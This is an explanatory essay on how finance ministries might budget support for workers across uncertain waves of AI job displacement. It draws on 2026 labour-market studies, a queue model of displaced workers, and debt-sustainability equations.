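# How governments can pace spending across successive waves of AI job disruption

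## Why the timing of support is a problem of its own

Governments have long supported people who lose their jobs with unemployment benefits, retraining, and sometimes a top-up if their next job pays less. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this support harder to time because it may displace workers in several waves, months or years apart, and nobody can forecast how many waves there will be or how bad each will get. During the first wave, a finance ministry has to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on people who are out of work now, without knowing whether a second and perhaps larger group will need the same money in three years.

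In a hypothetical case, a government can borrow another 60 billion before lenders charge it noticeably more, and full support for the first group of workers costs 40 billion. If no second wave comes, paying the full 40 billion is the right choice. If a second wave of the same size comes, the government can borrow only 20 billion more before its borrowing costs rise, which is half of what it needs. Paying 30 billion the first time would split the money evenly between the two waves, but it would leave the first group short for the sake of a second group that may never exist.

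For now, this is mostly a choice to prepare for. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though she expects change to speed up. Georgieva heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors governments' finances and lends to those in trouble. Her article also explains that money is the constraint because countries will need room in their budgets to support the people AI hits hardest, their debts are already high, and AI may shrink the tax base by reducing income from work.

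### The basic terms

Compensatory spending is public money that replaces lost income or helps displaced workers find other work. It includes a laid-off bookkeeper's weekly benefit and the fee for her nursing course. A wave is a period in which AI displaces workers much faster than before or after it. If most of a country's insurers replaced their claims staff with AI within the same eighteen months, and layoffs then fell back to a low level, those eighteen months would be a wave.

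How much a government can pay depends on its fiscal space, which is its room to spend or borrow more without endangering its access to credit or the stability of its finances. Similarly, a household at its credit limit can't borrow to mend its roof, even if the roof is leaking badly.

The remaining terms describe who decides on support and when. An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that supports incomes in a downturn without a new law. For example, someone whose working hours fall by a third owes less income tax. A trigger is a rule in law that starts, raises, lowers or ends support when a statistic crosses a set value. The statistic covers a whole region or country rather than one person's circumstances, so somebody has to choose the value. A reserve is money or borrowing authority that a government puts aside, with rules for its use, much as a family might agree to use its savings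 only for car repairs and medical bills.

### How fast, how large, how many

The speed, size and number of the waves of AI job disruption are separate unknowns, and a precaution against one may do little about the others.

Rapid AI adoption does damage even when it doesn't increase the total number of lost jobs. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, isolates this effect with a model in which AI eventually takes over a fixed share of work and only the pace varies. Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs. The queue clears faster as it grows, up to the economy's adjustment capacity, which is the largest number of displaced workers it can retrain and re-employ in a year. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the share of the workforce that loses its work to AI in a given year peaks at $i\kappa/4$, where $i$ is the share of work that AI eventually automates and $\kappa$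 is the speed of adoption. Faster adoption raises this peak without changing total displacement, which is $i(1-a_0)$, where $a_0$ is the fraction of that automation already in place at the start.

Levy Yeyati then compares two paths. On the slow one, adoption takes 14.6 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and displacement peaks at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, which he also takes as the economy's capacity to absorb displaced workers. On the fast one, the same climb takes 4.4 years, and his formula puts the peak at about 8.7 percent a year, more than three times that capacity. The queue of displaced workers lengthens, wages fall in the sectors that absorb them, and the share who persistently leave the labour force rises from 8 to 26 percent. He fitted the model to the 8 percent figure, a benchmark from data on displaced workers, while the 26 percent is the model's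 output and depends on how much capacity one assumes.

He also estimates that, through crowding, one extra job loss at the peak of the slow path costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. An extra job loss five years later costs them 0.46 years, though part of that drop comes from discounting later costs. So the harm from a layoff depends partly on when it happens.

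Money approved in the middle of a fast wave of job disruption can't expand support quickly, because instructors, training places and counsellors take time to find. Governments can prepare for a fast wave by having capacity, payment systems and legal rules in place beforehand.

The size of the disruption is uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. In the mildest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is unemployed. The paper attaches no probabilities to these outcomes. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027,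 so the small effects seen so far are consistent with either a small disruption or the early stage of a huge one.

With a range that wide, a fixed sum will almost certainly be too big or too small. Support whose cost rises and falls with the number of claimants works better, provided the government has arranged in advance how to finance the bad case. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report a similar conclusion from an IMF planning exercise with about 45 participants. They call for transfer systems that can scale quickly and that depend less on whether a person has had a formal job.

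The number of waves is the least studied of the three unknowns. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe "rolling AI shocks" that hit call-centre workers first, then some types of lawyers, and so on. In that scenario, about 3 million Americans are out of work or out of the labour force because of AI at any given time, and many millions pass through that state over a few decades. For comparison, the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States, eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. A commentary, AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), also predicts several waves. The first brings shocks to particular occupations, followed by broader displacement as AI completes whole streams of work, and finally a restructuring of the economy,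 though these phases may overlap. Neither work estimates the number of waves, and it's hard to see what evidence would support an estimate.

Because a government does not know how many waves of job disruption will come, it needs to keep some money in reserve, refill that reserve between waves, and set an end date for each programme. Without an end date, a programme designed for the first wave keeps using money meant for the second.

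Spare training capacity and a reserve fund compete for the same budget. A training centre kept half empty in a quiet year helps a government respond if job losses come quickly, but the money spent keeping it open can't go into the reserve.

### Jobs that return and jobs that do not

The support workers need also depends on whether the economy later replaces the jobs lost in a wave. After a temporary shock it does, in the same occupations or in new ones, but after a lasting fall in the demand for labour it does not. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, finds that much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how strong and fast job creation will be, and how quickly AI will advance and be adopted.

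Dynan and colleagues assume that if new jobs emerge but workers struggle to fit them, unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher and labour force participation 1 point lower. In their scenario of major permanent displacement, unemployment rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4 over three decades, while all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

Support through a temporary shock ends when people are back at work, so a government can reasonably borrow for it and repay later. After a lasting fall in employment, the government has to pay for support every year. Borrowing only postpones that expense, so the government eventually needs a permanent source of revenue, quite possibly while taxes on wages are bringing in less.

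Timing helps explain a dispute about unemployment insurance, which in the United States usually pays about half of a person's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an article in the magazine The Argument, defends it as a scalable system that already exists in all 50 states. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the research group Equitable Growth, counters that the system was not designed for major structural change. Unemployment insurance pays out without anyone having to prove that AI caused the layoff, which matters a great deal in the first months. But as Dynan and colleagues observe, a worker whose whole occupation has shrunk may need more than six months to train for another.

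There is also a middle case, in which jobs return but go mostly to other people. Dynan and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others on the American places most exposed to Chinese imports. Employment there generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people entered those labour markets. An official watching the local employment rate would have called the shock temporary, which would have been wrong for most of the people it hit.

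A wave of AI job losses will also be hard to recognize when it starts. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. If AI follows that pattern, the early figures will include both workers whose jobs will return when demand recovers and workers whose jobs are permanently gone.

### Running out early and helping too late

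A government that pays generously in the first wave can run out of funding early if, by the next wave, lenders want too much interest or voters have lost patience. Most of the harm falls on workers in the later waves, including people whose taxes paid for the first round of help. People who rely on other public services also suffer if the government has to cut those services in a hurry.

The risk is not remote. The average debt ratio, which is public debt as a percentage of a year's GDP, is close to 100 percent, the highest since the Second World War, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). Between February and September 2026, the average interest rate on ten-year government bonds in the G7 countries rose by more than 1.1 percentage points. This is hard to plan around because nobody knows how much debt is too much, and a treasury may learn its limit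 only after passing it. The IMF's head of fiscal affairs, Rodrigo Valdés, said that "tipping points are unknown", in Morningstar's *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To* (2026).

The opposite error is helping too late, which can leave the people displaced by the first wave with scarring, a lasting loss of earnings, health or attachment to work. Dynan and colleagues report that a decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. They also report that men with long service who lost their jobs died at much higher rates in the following year than comparable men who kept theirs. The gap narrowed but was still visible two decades later. Equitable Growth points out that most unemployment benefits also exclude new entrants, and that people who can't get into work later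 earn less and advance more slowly than those who started in better times.

These studies show that losing a job does lasting harm, but not that earlier money would have prevented it. The best evidence for earlier support in Dynan and colleagues' review is Benjamin Hyman's estimate of how a federal programme affected workers displaced by trade. Training and other help raised their wages, employment and earnings over the following decade, although the effect on yearly earnings had faded by the end. This suggests that prompt help does some good, but gives little reason to think it undoes the damage.

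Helping people too late and running out of money each make the other more likely, so a cautious government should not simply spend less on the first wave. In Levy Yeyati's model, people who give up on the queue move to disability insurance or retirement. A government that helped the first wave too late could therefore enter the second with more long-term claimants and fewer taxpayers, having saved less than it expected. A government that has run out of money will also be late to help the next wave, even if it intends to act early.

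### Where the ideas come from

There is no established literature on repeated AI job shocks as a budgeting problem. The 2026 papers on AI and public finance address parts of it, but each follows a single transition. Dynan and colleagues trace American federal debt over thirty years, with job losses arriving at a moderate pace. Barhoumi and colleagues compare two five-year paths, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Levy Yeyati's benchmark leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes to pay for benefits, so the budget plays hardly any role in it. None of these works includes a treasury that has to pay for one wave while keeping money for the next.

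The missing parts have to come from older research on fiscal space, automatic stabilisers, disaster funds and spending during the Covid-19 pandemic. None of it fits perfectly. Research on stabilisers mostly concerns recessions, after which employers hire again. Disaster funds are closest in form because storms also come repeatedly and in unknown sizes, but a storm ends within days and planners have decades of loss records. The pandemic came in waves, and governments extended and withdrew support several times, but they could expect most workplaces to reopen.

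A government would start by describing the waves it might face and estimating how much it can spend. It would then divide the money between now and later and decide which programmes come first. It needs those decisions before it can sensibly write the triggers, set up the reserve, and plan how to extend or end support from one wave to the next.

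## Describing the waves: how fast, how large and how many

Labour market data in late 2026 show a slump in hiring, mostly of young people into office jobs, but no wave of AI job losses. AI may be partly responsible for the slump.

### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

A wave would appear as a jump in the displacement flow, the share of the workforce that loses work to AI in a given year. Unemployment statistics can't isolate this flow because they count everyone without work, whatever the cause. The nearest thing to a direct measurement is a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 percent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent linked a promotion to it. Three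 percent over about three and a half years is a little under 1 percent a year. But this estimate is based on fewer than 40 people's own views of why they lost a job, so it's a rough guide at best.

Dixon's question also misses people who were never hired. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a study by the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and the retraining nonprofit RAISE US. According to the study, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people who never got hired, not to layoffs.

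The 1.5 million is the gap between a head count and a trend line, so it depends on which years define the trend. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. It may also matter that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Even if AI caused the whole gap, none of it would count towards the displacement flow, which covers only people who lose a job. A government that watched only layoffs would miss people who never had a job, many of whom would have no claim to unemployment benefit.

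Studies of young workers also point to weak hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from the largest American payroll software provider. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent in relative terms, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls came mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most AI-exposed new graduates. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

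How much of this is due to AI is still in dispute. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found AI was not the main cause of graduate unemployment. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents evidence from the consultancy PwC that employers are changing what they ask of beginners, which shuts out young applicants even where the jobs still exist.

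*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations using records of what people actually use AI for. In heavily exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. This comes close to contradicting Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who found the adjustment mostly in employment, with little in pay. Part of the conflict may arise because Edlich and Slok follow whole occupations, where steady employment among experienced workers could hide a fall among the young.

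The IMF's statements in October 2026 were also mixed. Georgieva wrote that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. Exposure is a poor guide to displacement because it includes jobs that AI makes more productive. She also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, reports that at an event in Bangkok that month she called the coming disruption a "slow-moving tsunami" but said that AI was so far shifting the demand for people, not shrinking it. At the same event, Singapore's president expressed concern about first jobs. The share of Singapore's graduates who found full-time work fell from 79.4 percent in 2024 to 74.4 percent in 2025.

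Measures of AI capability have moved much faster than any of these job figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ranks tasks by how long they would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, put the longest measured horizon on software tasks at around five hours in early 2026. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase a year.

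A time horizon is not a forecast of layoffs, because the tasks are largely software work and an employer usually needs more than a 50 percent chance of success. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that horizons are shorter at 80 percent reliability, though they also grow exponentially, and that the figure for any one model is noisy. METR's figures also don't measure whether companies use the models. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent, yet unclear regulation, compliance costs, organisational inertia and distrust still hold adoption back. How fast people lose jobs will depend largely on how quickly those obstacles ease.

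### From adoption to a queue of displaced workers

Levy Yeyati uses an S-shaped adoption curve in which $a$, the fraction of eventual automation already in place, grows at a rate of $\kappa a(1-a)$ a year, where $\kappa$ is the speed of adoption. Growth is slow while few have switched, fastest when adoption is half complete, and slow again when little work is left to automate.

If AI eventually automates a share $i$ of all work, the displacement flow is $i\kappa a(1-a)$. The term $a(1-a)$ is largest at the halfway point, where it equals one quarter, so the flow peaks at $i\kappa/4$. Levy Yeyati sets $i$ at 35 percent and starts with a tenth of that automation in place. On his slow path, where $\kappa$ is 0.30, the flow peaks at 2.625 percent a year, a little over seven years after the start. On the fast path, where $\kappa$ is 1, it peaks at 8.75 percent a year after 2.2 years. A government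 on that path that waited until adoption reached 10 percent before drafting a law would have about two years before the peak to pass it, set up the programme and start paying people.

The number of displaced workers who get through the queue for retraining and new jobs each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho U/Z}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of people in the queue, $Z$ is the economy's adjustment capacity and $\rho$ is the rate at which a worker would get through with no congestion. Levy Yeyati takes $\rho$ from records of a federal training programme. His value of 1.26 a year means an average of about nine and a half months from losing a job to holding a new one. When the queue holds one year's worth of capacity, the formula puts the average wait at about 17 months. At five years' worth it is about five years, because total completions have hit the ceiling and each new arrival only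 makes the line longer.

In the model, workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, through disability insurance in middle age or retirement later on, and they take it if it is worth more to them than staying. A fast wave makes staying less attractive because workers wait longer for a job and because the crowd moving into the same fields lowers pay there. To set how readily people leave, Levy Yeyati used a January 2024 American survey of displaced workers. About 4 percent of those under 35 had left the labour force, compared with 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67 and 8 percent across all ages. He also used evidence that people are less likely to drop out when unemployment benefits last longer.

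In the model, 31.5 percent of the workforce loses its work on either path. The main result is that the share of displaced workers who leave the workforce for good rises from 8.0 percent on the slow path to 26.0 percent on the fast one, or from about 2.5 percent to about 8.2 percent of the whole workforce. With half the adjustment capacity, the exit rate among displaced workers is 24.4 percent even on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast one.

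An extra layoff at the slow path's peak costs other people in the queue 1.29 years of average earnings, on top of 1.22 years for the worker's own transition. Doubling capacity cuts the cost to others to 0.31 years, while halving capacity raises it to 1.85 years. A company choosing when to automate pays none of these costs, so it may automate at the worst moment even when society would gain from a delay.

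### What the results depend on

Faster adoption also brings AI's benefits sooner, and Levy Yeyati calculates how large they must be to outweigh the damage. On his main assumptions, AI would have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent by the time adoption is complete. If time outside work is given no value, the required gain is 12.0 percent. He compares these figures with a range of about 4 to 9 percent derived from OECD estimates. The benefits of faster adoption therefore outweigh the damage only if the productivity gain is near the top of that range and the time of people who have stopped working is given some value.

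This threshold depends heavily on how much work AI eventually automates. The required gain drops to 3.8 percent if AI takes over 25 percent of work instead of 35, and rises to 9.9 percent if it takes over 45. It also ranges from 6.1 to 9.5 percent depending on the value placed on time outside work. Letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers it only to 6.5 percent, which suggests that gradual expansion would come too late to help much in a fast wave.

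The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured adjustment capacity. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to the peak of his slow path, then tries values from a sixth to twice that level. In an American labour force of roughly 170 million, his main value means placing about 4.5 million displaced workers a year. The main federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find work without such a programme, so the comparison doesn't prove his figure is too high, but it shows how little of the assumed capacity a government directly controls.

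The 35 percent figure is also a scenario, and a severe one. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on the pace of AI adoption. Even 16 million is less than a tenth of the labour force. If these estimates are closer to the truth, the queue would be far shorter at any speed of disruption.

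### One wave or two

Levy Yeyati models only one wave, but his formula can also illustrate two. If 35 percent of work is automated in a single wave at a speed of 1, displacement peaks at 8.75 percent of the workforce a year. If the same automation comes in two equal waves of 17.5 percent that peak five years apart, displacement peaks twice, at about 4.5 percent a year each time. Each wave alone would peak at about 4.4 percent, and the tail of the other adds the rest.

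Halving the peak to 4.5 percent would be a large improvement for training centres and benefit offices, but the peak would still be well above the assumed capacity of 2.625 percent. Midway between the peaks, the flow drops only to about 2.5 percent. Each wave displaces 17.5 percent of the workforce, and re-employing that many people at 2.625 percent a year takes almost seven years. The next wave peaks after five years, so in this example the queue of displaced workers never clears between waves.

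The queue would be somewhat shorter if people left the labour force, and longer if retraining ran below its ceiling. Either way, a fall in layoffs is weak evidence that a government can stop paying for one wave and start saving for the next. In this example, the queue would clear only if the peaks were about seven years apart or the economy had more capacity.

### What could produce separate waves

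AI capability could improve smoothly and still displace workers in bursts. Current models handle some tasks easily while failing at others that look no harder. An insurer may keep its claims handlers while AI does most of their work badly or needs constant checking, then let many go once a new model can do that work reliably. If the same model reaches every insurer in the same month, the layoffs could come close together. This is plausible, but the evidence so far includes no clear example large enough to show up in national employment.

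Differences between sectors could spread the bursts over many years. In the slower of Barhoumi and colleagues' two scenarios, occupational licences and requirements for human supervision hold back AI in services, while safety rules and job protection slow down robots in mining, construction and manufacturing. Lightly regulated office work would then be automated first, followed by licensed professions when the rules change, and physical work when robots become cheap and legal to use. Ramírez and colleagues expect most of the decline to be in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics. Replacing a driver requires different technology and legal permission from replacing an administrator, so there is little reason to expect the two to happen together.

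Recessions are the cause with the best historical support. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, showed that essentially all of the employment loss in routine occupations came during downturns. Routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly-line work, follow set procedures, so machines and software can replace them more easily. When output recovered after recent recessions, those jobs did not come back. A common explanation is that companies put off reorganising while orders are strong, because the disruption would reduce sales. In a slump they have less output to lose and are cutting staff anyway, and when demand returns they buy software instead of rehiring.

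The timing doesn't prove that technology was responsible, because factories and building firms lay people off in every recession, with or without new machines. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn provided stronger evidence in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), which compared job advertisements in American cities after the 2007–09 recession. Employers in the hardest-hit cities raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. These increases came with more capital investment and were largest in routine office occupations, which is roughly what one would expect if the recession had prompted firms to automate.

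If AI follows this pattern, the current slump in hiring could last for years and then turn into mass layoffs in the next downturn. AI could help cause that downturn. The slower scenario from Barhoumi and colleagues includes a loss of confidence in 2027, when investors find the returns disappointing and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble. A wave of layoffs that started this way would arrive just as tax revenue fell.

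### The case for slow drift

Distinct waves may well never come. Thousands of firms would adopt AI on different schedules across hundreds of occupations, and many small shocks can add up to a fairly steady total. A call-centre worker would see demand for their work collapse suddenly, while the national figures would barely change from one year to the next.

A gradual decline also produces fewer layoffs for the same number of lost jobs. Dynan and colleagues explain that when demand for a skill falls slowly, some people who have it retire and new workers choose other fields. The American data on missing hires resemble this pattern. Total effects might also stay small. Dynan and colleagues cite Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as several major technologies arrived. They also cite a survey in which half of Americans said that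 AI worried them more than it excited them, while only a tenth said the reverse. Public resistance on that scale could slow adoption.

The weakness of this case is that it depends on conditions that may not last. Companies can reduce staff through retirement only as fast as people retire, and if AI can do several years' worth of a department's work within months, a competitor that cuts jobs immediately will have lower costs. The decline in routine jobs also looked gradual in the long-run trend, although the losses came in recessions. Drift best describes what has happened so far, and a government should plan for it to continue, but a few years of drift would not rule out a later wave.

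Nor is drift harmless, since a long wait for a first job can also do lasting damage.

### Comparing the official scenarios

The IMF exercise and the paper by Dynan and colleagues contain the most useful scenarios for a finance ministry, but they describe different things. In the IMF exercise, Barhoumi and colleagues vary only how AI spreads. In both of their scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. They took that timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, and it is much faster than economists' median forecasts.

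In the baseline diffusion scenario, adoption is slow and uneven. Licences, unions and political protection shield many older workers, while younger workers face more risk of displacement and discouraged people leave the labour force. In the runaway diffusion scenario, AI spreads through services and industry with minimal regulation, some firms operate with few or no employees, and workers are displaced early. Neither scenario includes an employment figure, so a ministry can't calculate the cost of either without supplying its own.

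Dynan and colleagues supply figures but assume a slower pace. In their two scenarios of job loss, higher unemployment and lower participation together reduce the number of people working by 2 and 6 percent. Spread evenly over thirty years, the larger figure is a net loss of 0.2 percent a year. Gross losses would be higher, because many people would lose a job and later find another. Fortune (2026) reports a Brookings Institution projection of about 6 million fewer Americans working by 2036, a loss similar to that of the Covid-19 pandemic. This projection falls between the two scenarios in size, but the losses come sooner.

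Levy Yeyati's fast path is harsher than any of these. In it, 8.2 percent of the workforce leaves the labour force over roughly a decade, which is more than the whole shortfall in Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario. The difference arises partly because he assumes a larger share of automation and partly because he includes the queue, which the other models leave out. A ministry could reasonably use Dynan and colleagues' figures for the long-run level of employment and Levy Yeyati's model to check what happens if the losses bunch together. The effect on public debt is a separate calculation that depends heavily on how much AI adds to growth.

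### Paths to plan for

Nobody can attach sound probabilities to these possibilities, but five paths cover most of the differences that would change how a ministry pays for support. The percentages come from American data or from models with assumed inputs, so a ministry can use them to test a budget but not as forecasts.

| Path | What happens | Figure to test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
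| Slow drift | Employers hire less and lay off few people | Just under 1 percent of the workforce displaced a year, plus missing hires | Many of those affected never had a job to lose |
| One fast wave | Most adoption takes place within four or five years | Peak of 8.75 percent a year | Displacement peaks about two years after adoption reaches 10 percent |
| Two waves close together | Half the displacement comes each time, five years apart | Peak of 4.5 percent a year, twice | The queue from one wave remains when the next arrives |
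| A wave in a recession | Drift turns into layoffs, and employers don't rehire | Peak of 4.5 percent a year on top of an ordinary recession | Revenue falls, and lasting losses look temporary |
| A lasting fall in employment | Too few new jobs replace the old ones | 6 percent fewer people working after thirty years | Support has no natural end |

The numbers in the recession row have the least evidence behind them. No study estimates how much AI displacement a downturn would bring forward, so the 4.5 percent comes from the two-wave illustration. A recession wave still belongs near the top of the list because it combines heavy demand for support with falling revenue, and because past automation gives more reason to expect a wave in a recession than in good times.

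Each country would need to replace the American inputs with its own. Adjustment capacity is the most worth measuring. If displacement peaked at 4.5 percent of workers a year, an economy that could place 5 percent in new jobs would manage, but one that could place only 2 percent would have a backlog lasting years. Employment services could start by recording how long displaced workers take to find lasting work when layoffs are low, and how much longer they take when layoffs rise.

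## Estimating how much the budget can bear

Once a finance ministry has estimated the cost of each possible path of job losses, it still has to work out how that cost would affect public debt. The calculation takes one short equation, but it's much harder to judge how much debt is too much, and whether AI will bring in extra revenue before or after the government has to spend more on displaced workers.

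### The debt equation

Next year's debt ratio depends on this year's ratio, the interest rate, economic growth and the budget:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t \times \frac{1+r}{1+g} + b_{t+1}$$

Here $d_t$ is the debt ratio at the end of this year, $r$ is the average interest rate the government pays on its debt, and $g$ is the growth rate of GDP. $b_{t+1}$ is next year's primary deficit, which is spending excluding interest payments, minus revenue, as a percentage of GDP. Both rates must treat inflation the same way, so a ministry that uses the nominal interest rate must also use nominal GDP growth.

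Suppose a government owes 100 in an economy that produces 100 a year, pays 4 percent interest, and sees GDP grow by 3 percent. A year later it owes 104 in an economy that produces 103, so its debt ratio is about 101 percent, even though taxes covered all its spending except interest. Compensatory spending can add to the primary deficit, and each 1 percent of GDP in primary deficit raises the debt ratio by another point. Debt can also jump for reasons outside the equation, such as a bank rescue or, in a country that borrows in dollars, a fall in its own currency.

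Now suppose that debt starts at 100 percent of GDP, the budget otherwise balances before interest, and three waves of AI job losses cost 3 percent of GDP each, at the end of years 1, 4 and 7. For a sense of scale, if wages make up half of GDP, 3 percent of GDP would pay half the average wage for a year to 12 percent of the workforce. If interest and growth are equal, the factor $(1+r)/(1+g)$ is 1, and after ten years debt is 109 percent of GDP. If the factor is 1.01, debt is

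$$100(1.01)^{10} + 3(1.01)^{9} + 3(1.01)^{6} + 3(1.01)^{3} \approx 120.$$

Of the 20 extra points, the waves account for 9 and interest on the borrowing to cover them for about 0.6. The other 10.5 come from debt the government already had. A gap of about one percentage point between the interest rate and the growth rate therefore costs more over the decade than all three waves together. A ministry that predicted the cost of the waves perfectly could still miss the final figure by 10 points.

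Interest alone is a weak reason to delay help. By year 10, the 3 points spent on the first wave grow to 3.3, and the 3 points spent on the last wave grow to 3.1. Repaying everything has a more noticeable cost. To bring debt back to 100 percent of GDP by the end of the decade, the government would need a primary surplus of about 1.9 percent of GDP every year, excluding spending on the waves, or 0.9 percent if the interest rate equaled the growth rate.

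### How much debt is too much

The equation gives a path for debt but no ceiling. *Fiscal Space* (Ostry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2010), an IMF note, estimates a ceiling from each country's own record of responding to rising debt. When debt is moderate, governments usually raise taxes or cut spending enough to stabilise the debt ratio when it rises. When debt is very high, the usual response is no longer enough. The debt ratio at which this happens is the debt limit, and the note defines fiscal space as the distance between that limit and current debt.

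Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Fiscal Fatigue, Fiscal Space and Debt Sustainability in Advanced Economies*, set this out formally. A government's primary surplus is $\mu + f(d)$, where $f(d)$ is its usual response to existing debt and $\mu$ covers other lasting influences on the budget. Holding the debt ratio steady takes a surplus of roughly $(r-g)d$. Leaving aside shocks and the risk of default, the debt limit is the highest value of $d$ at which

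$$\mu + f(d) = (r-g)d.$$

Above that value, the surplus is too small to stop debt from rising, and the shortfall grows as debt does. In data on 23 advanced economies from 1970 to 2007, surpluses barely responded to debt when it was low and rose with it in the middle range. The response then weakened, and at very high levels of debt, surpluses fell. The researchers call this fiscal fatigue. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they say it begins when debt reaches around 100 percent of GDP, close to today's average.

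A country's debt limit is sensitive to interest rates. In a simplified example, suppose a country has never sustained a primary surplus above 2 percent of GDP. If its interest rate exceeds its growth rate by 1 percentage point, it can hold debt steady at up to about 200 percent of GDP, but a gap of 2 points lowers that limit to about 100 percent.

The real limit is lower than this calculation suggests because lenders charge more interest as default becomes more likely, and the extra interest makes default more likely still. According to the CEPR column, a government can go from paying the ordinary interest rate to finding no lenders while its debt rises by less than about 5 percent of GDP. Two of the three waves in the example would be enough to cross that range. The model also implies that sustainable debt may become unsustainable just because lenders raise their estimate of how bad a future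 shock could be. A government could therefore lose fiscal space if lenders started to expect mass AI layoffs before any had occurred.

One weakness of these estimates is that they assume governments will behave as they did before. In 2011, Ghosh and colleagues put Greece, Italy, Japan and Portugal among the countries with the least fiscal space, and Australia, South Korea, New Zealand and the Nordic countries among those with the most. Greece had already lost access to lenders and taken a bailout in 2010, but Japan was still borrowing without difficulty more than a decade later. The historical record also contains no shock that resembles repeated AI job losses. Ostry and colleagues advise staying well below the limit, partly because their estimate leaves out the risk that lenders will refuse to renew loans as they fall due.

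Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, was much more optimistic. In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), he observed that the interest rate on safe American government debt had usually been below the growth rate. When that holds, the factor in the debt equation is less than 1, and old debt shrinks relative to the economy without a tax increase. With a factor of 0.99, the three waves in the example would leave debt at 99 percent of GDP after ten years, slightly below where it started. Blanchard concluded that public debt "may have no fiscal cost", though it may still do harm by reducing private investment.

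Blanchard also warned that if investors come to believe a government's debt is risky, they demand a higher interest rate, which makes the debt riskier. He called this argument very relevant and wrote that he was not making a case for more debt.

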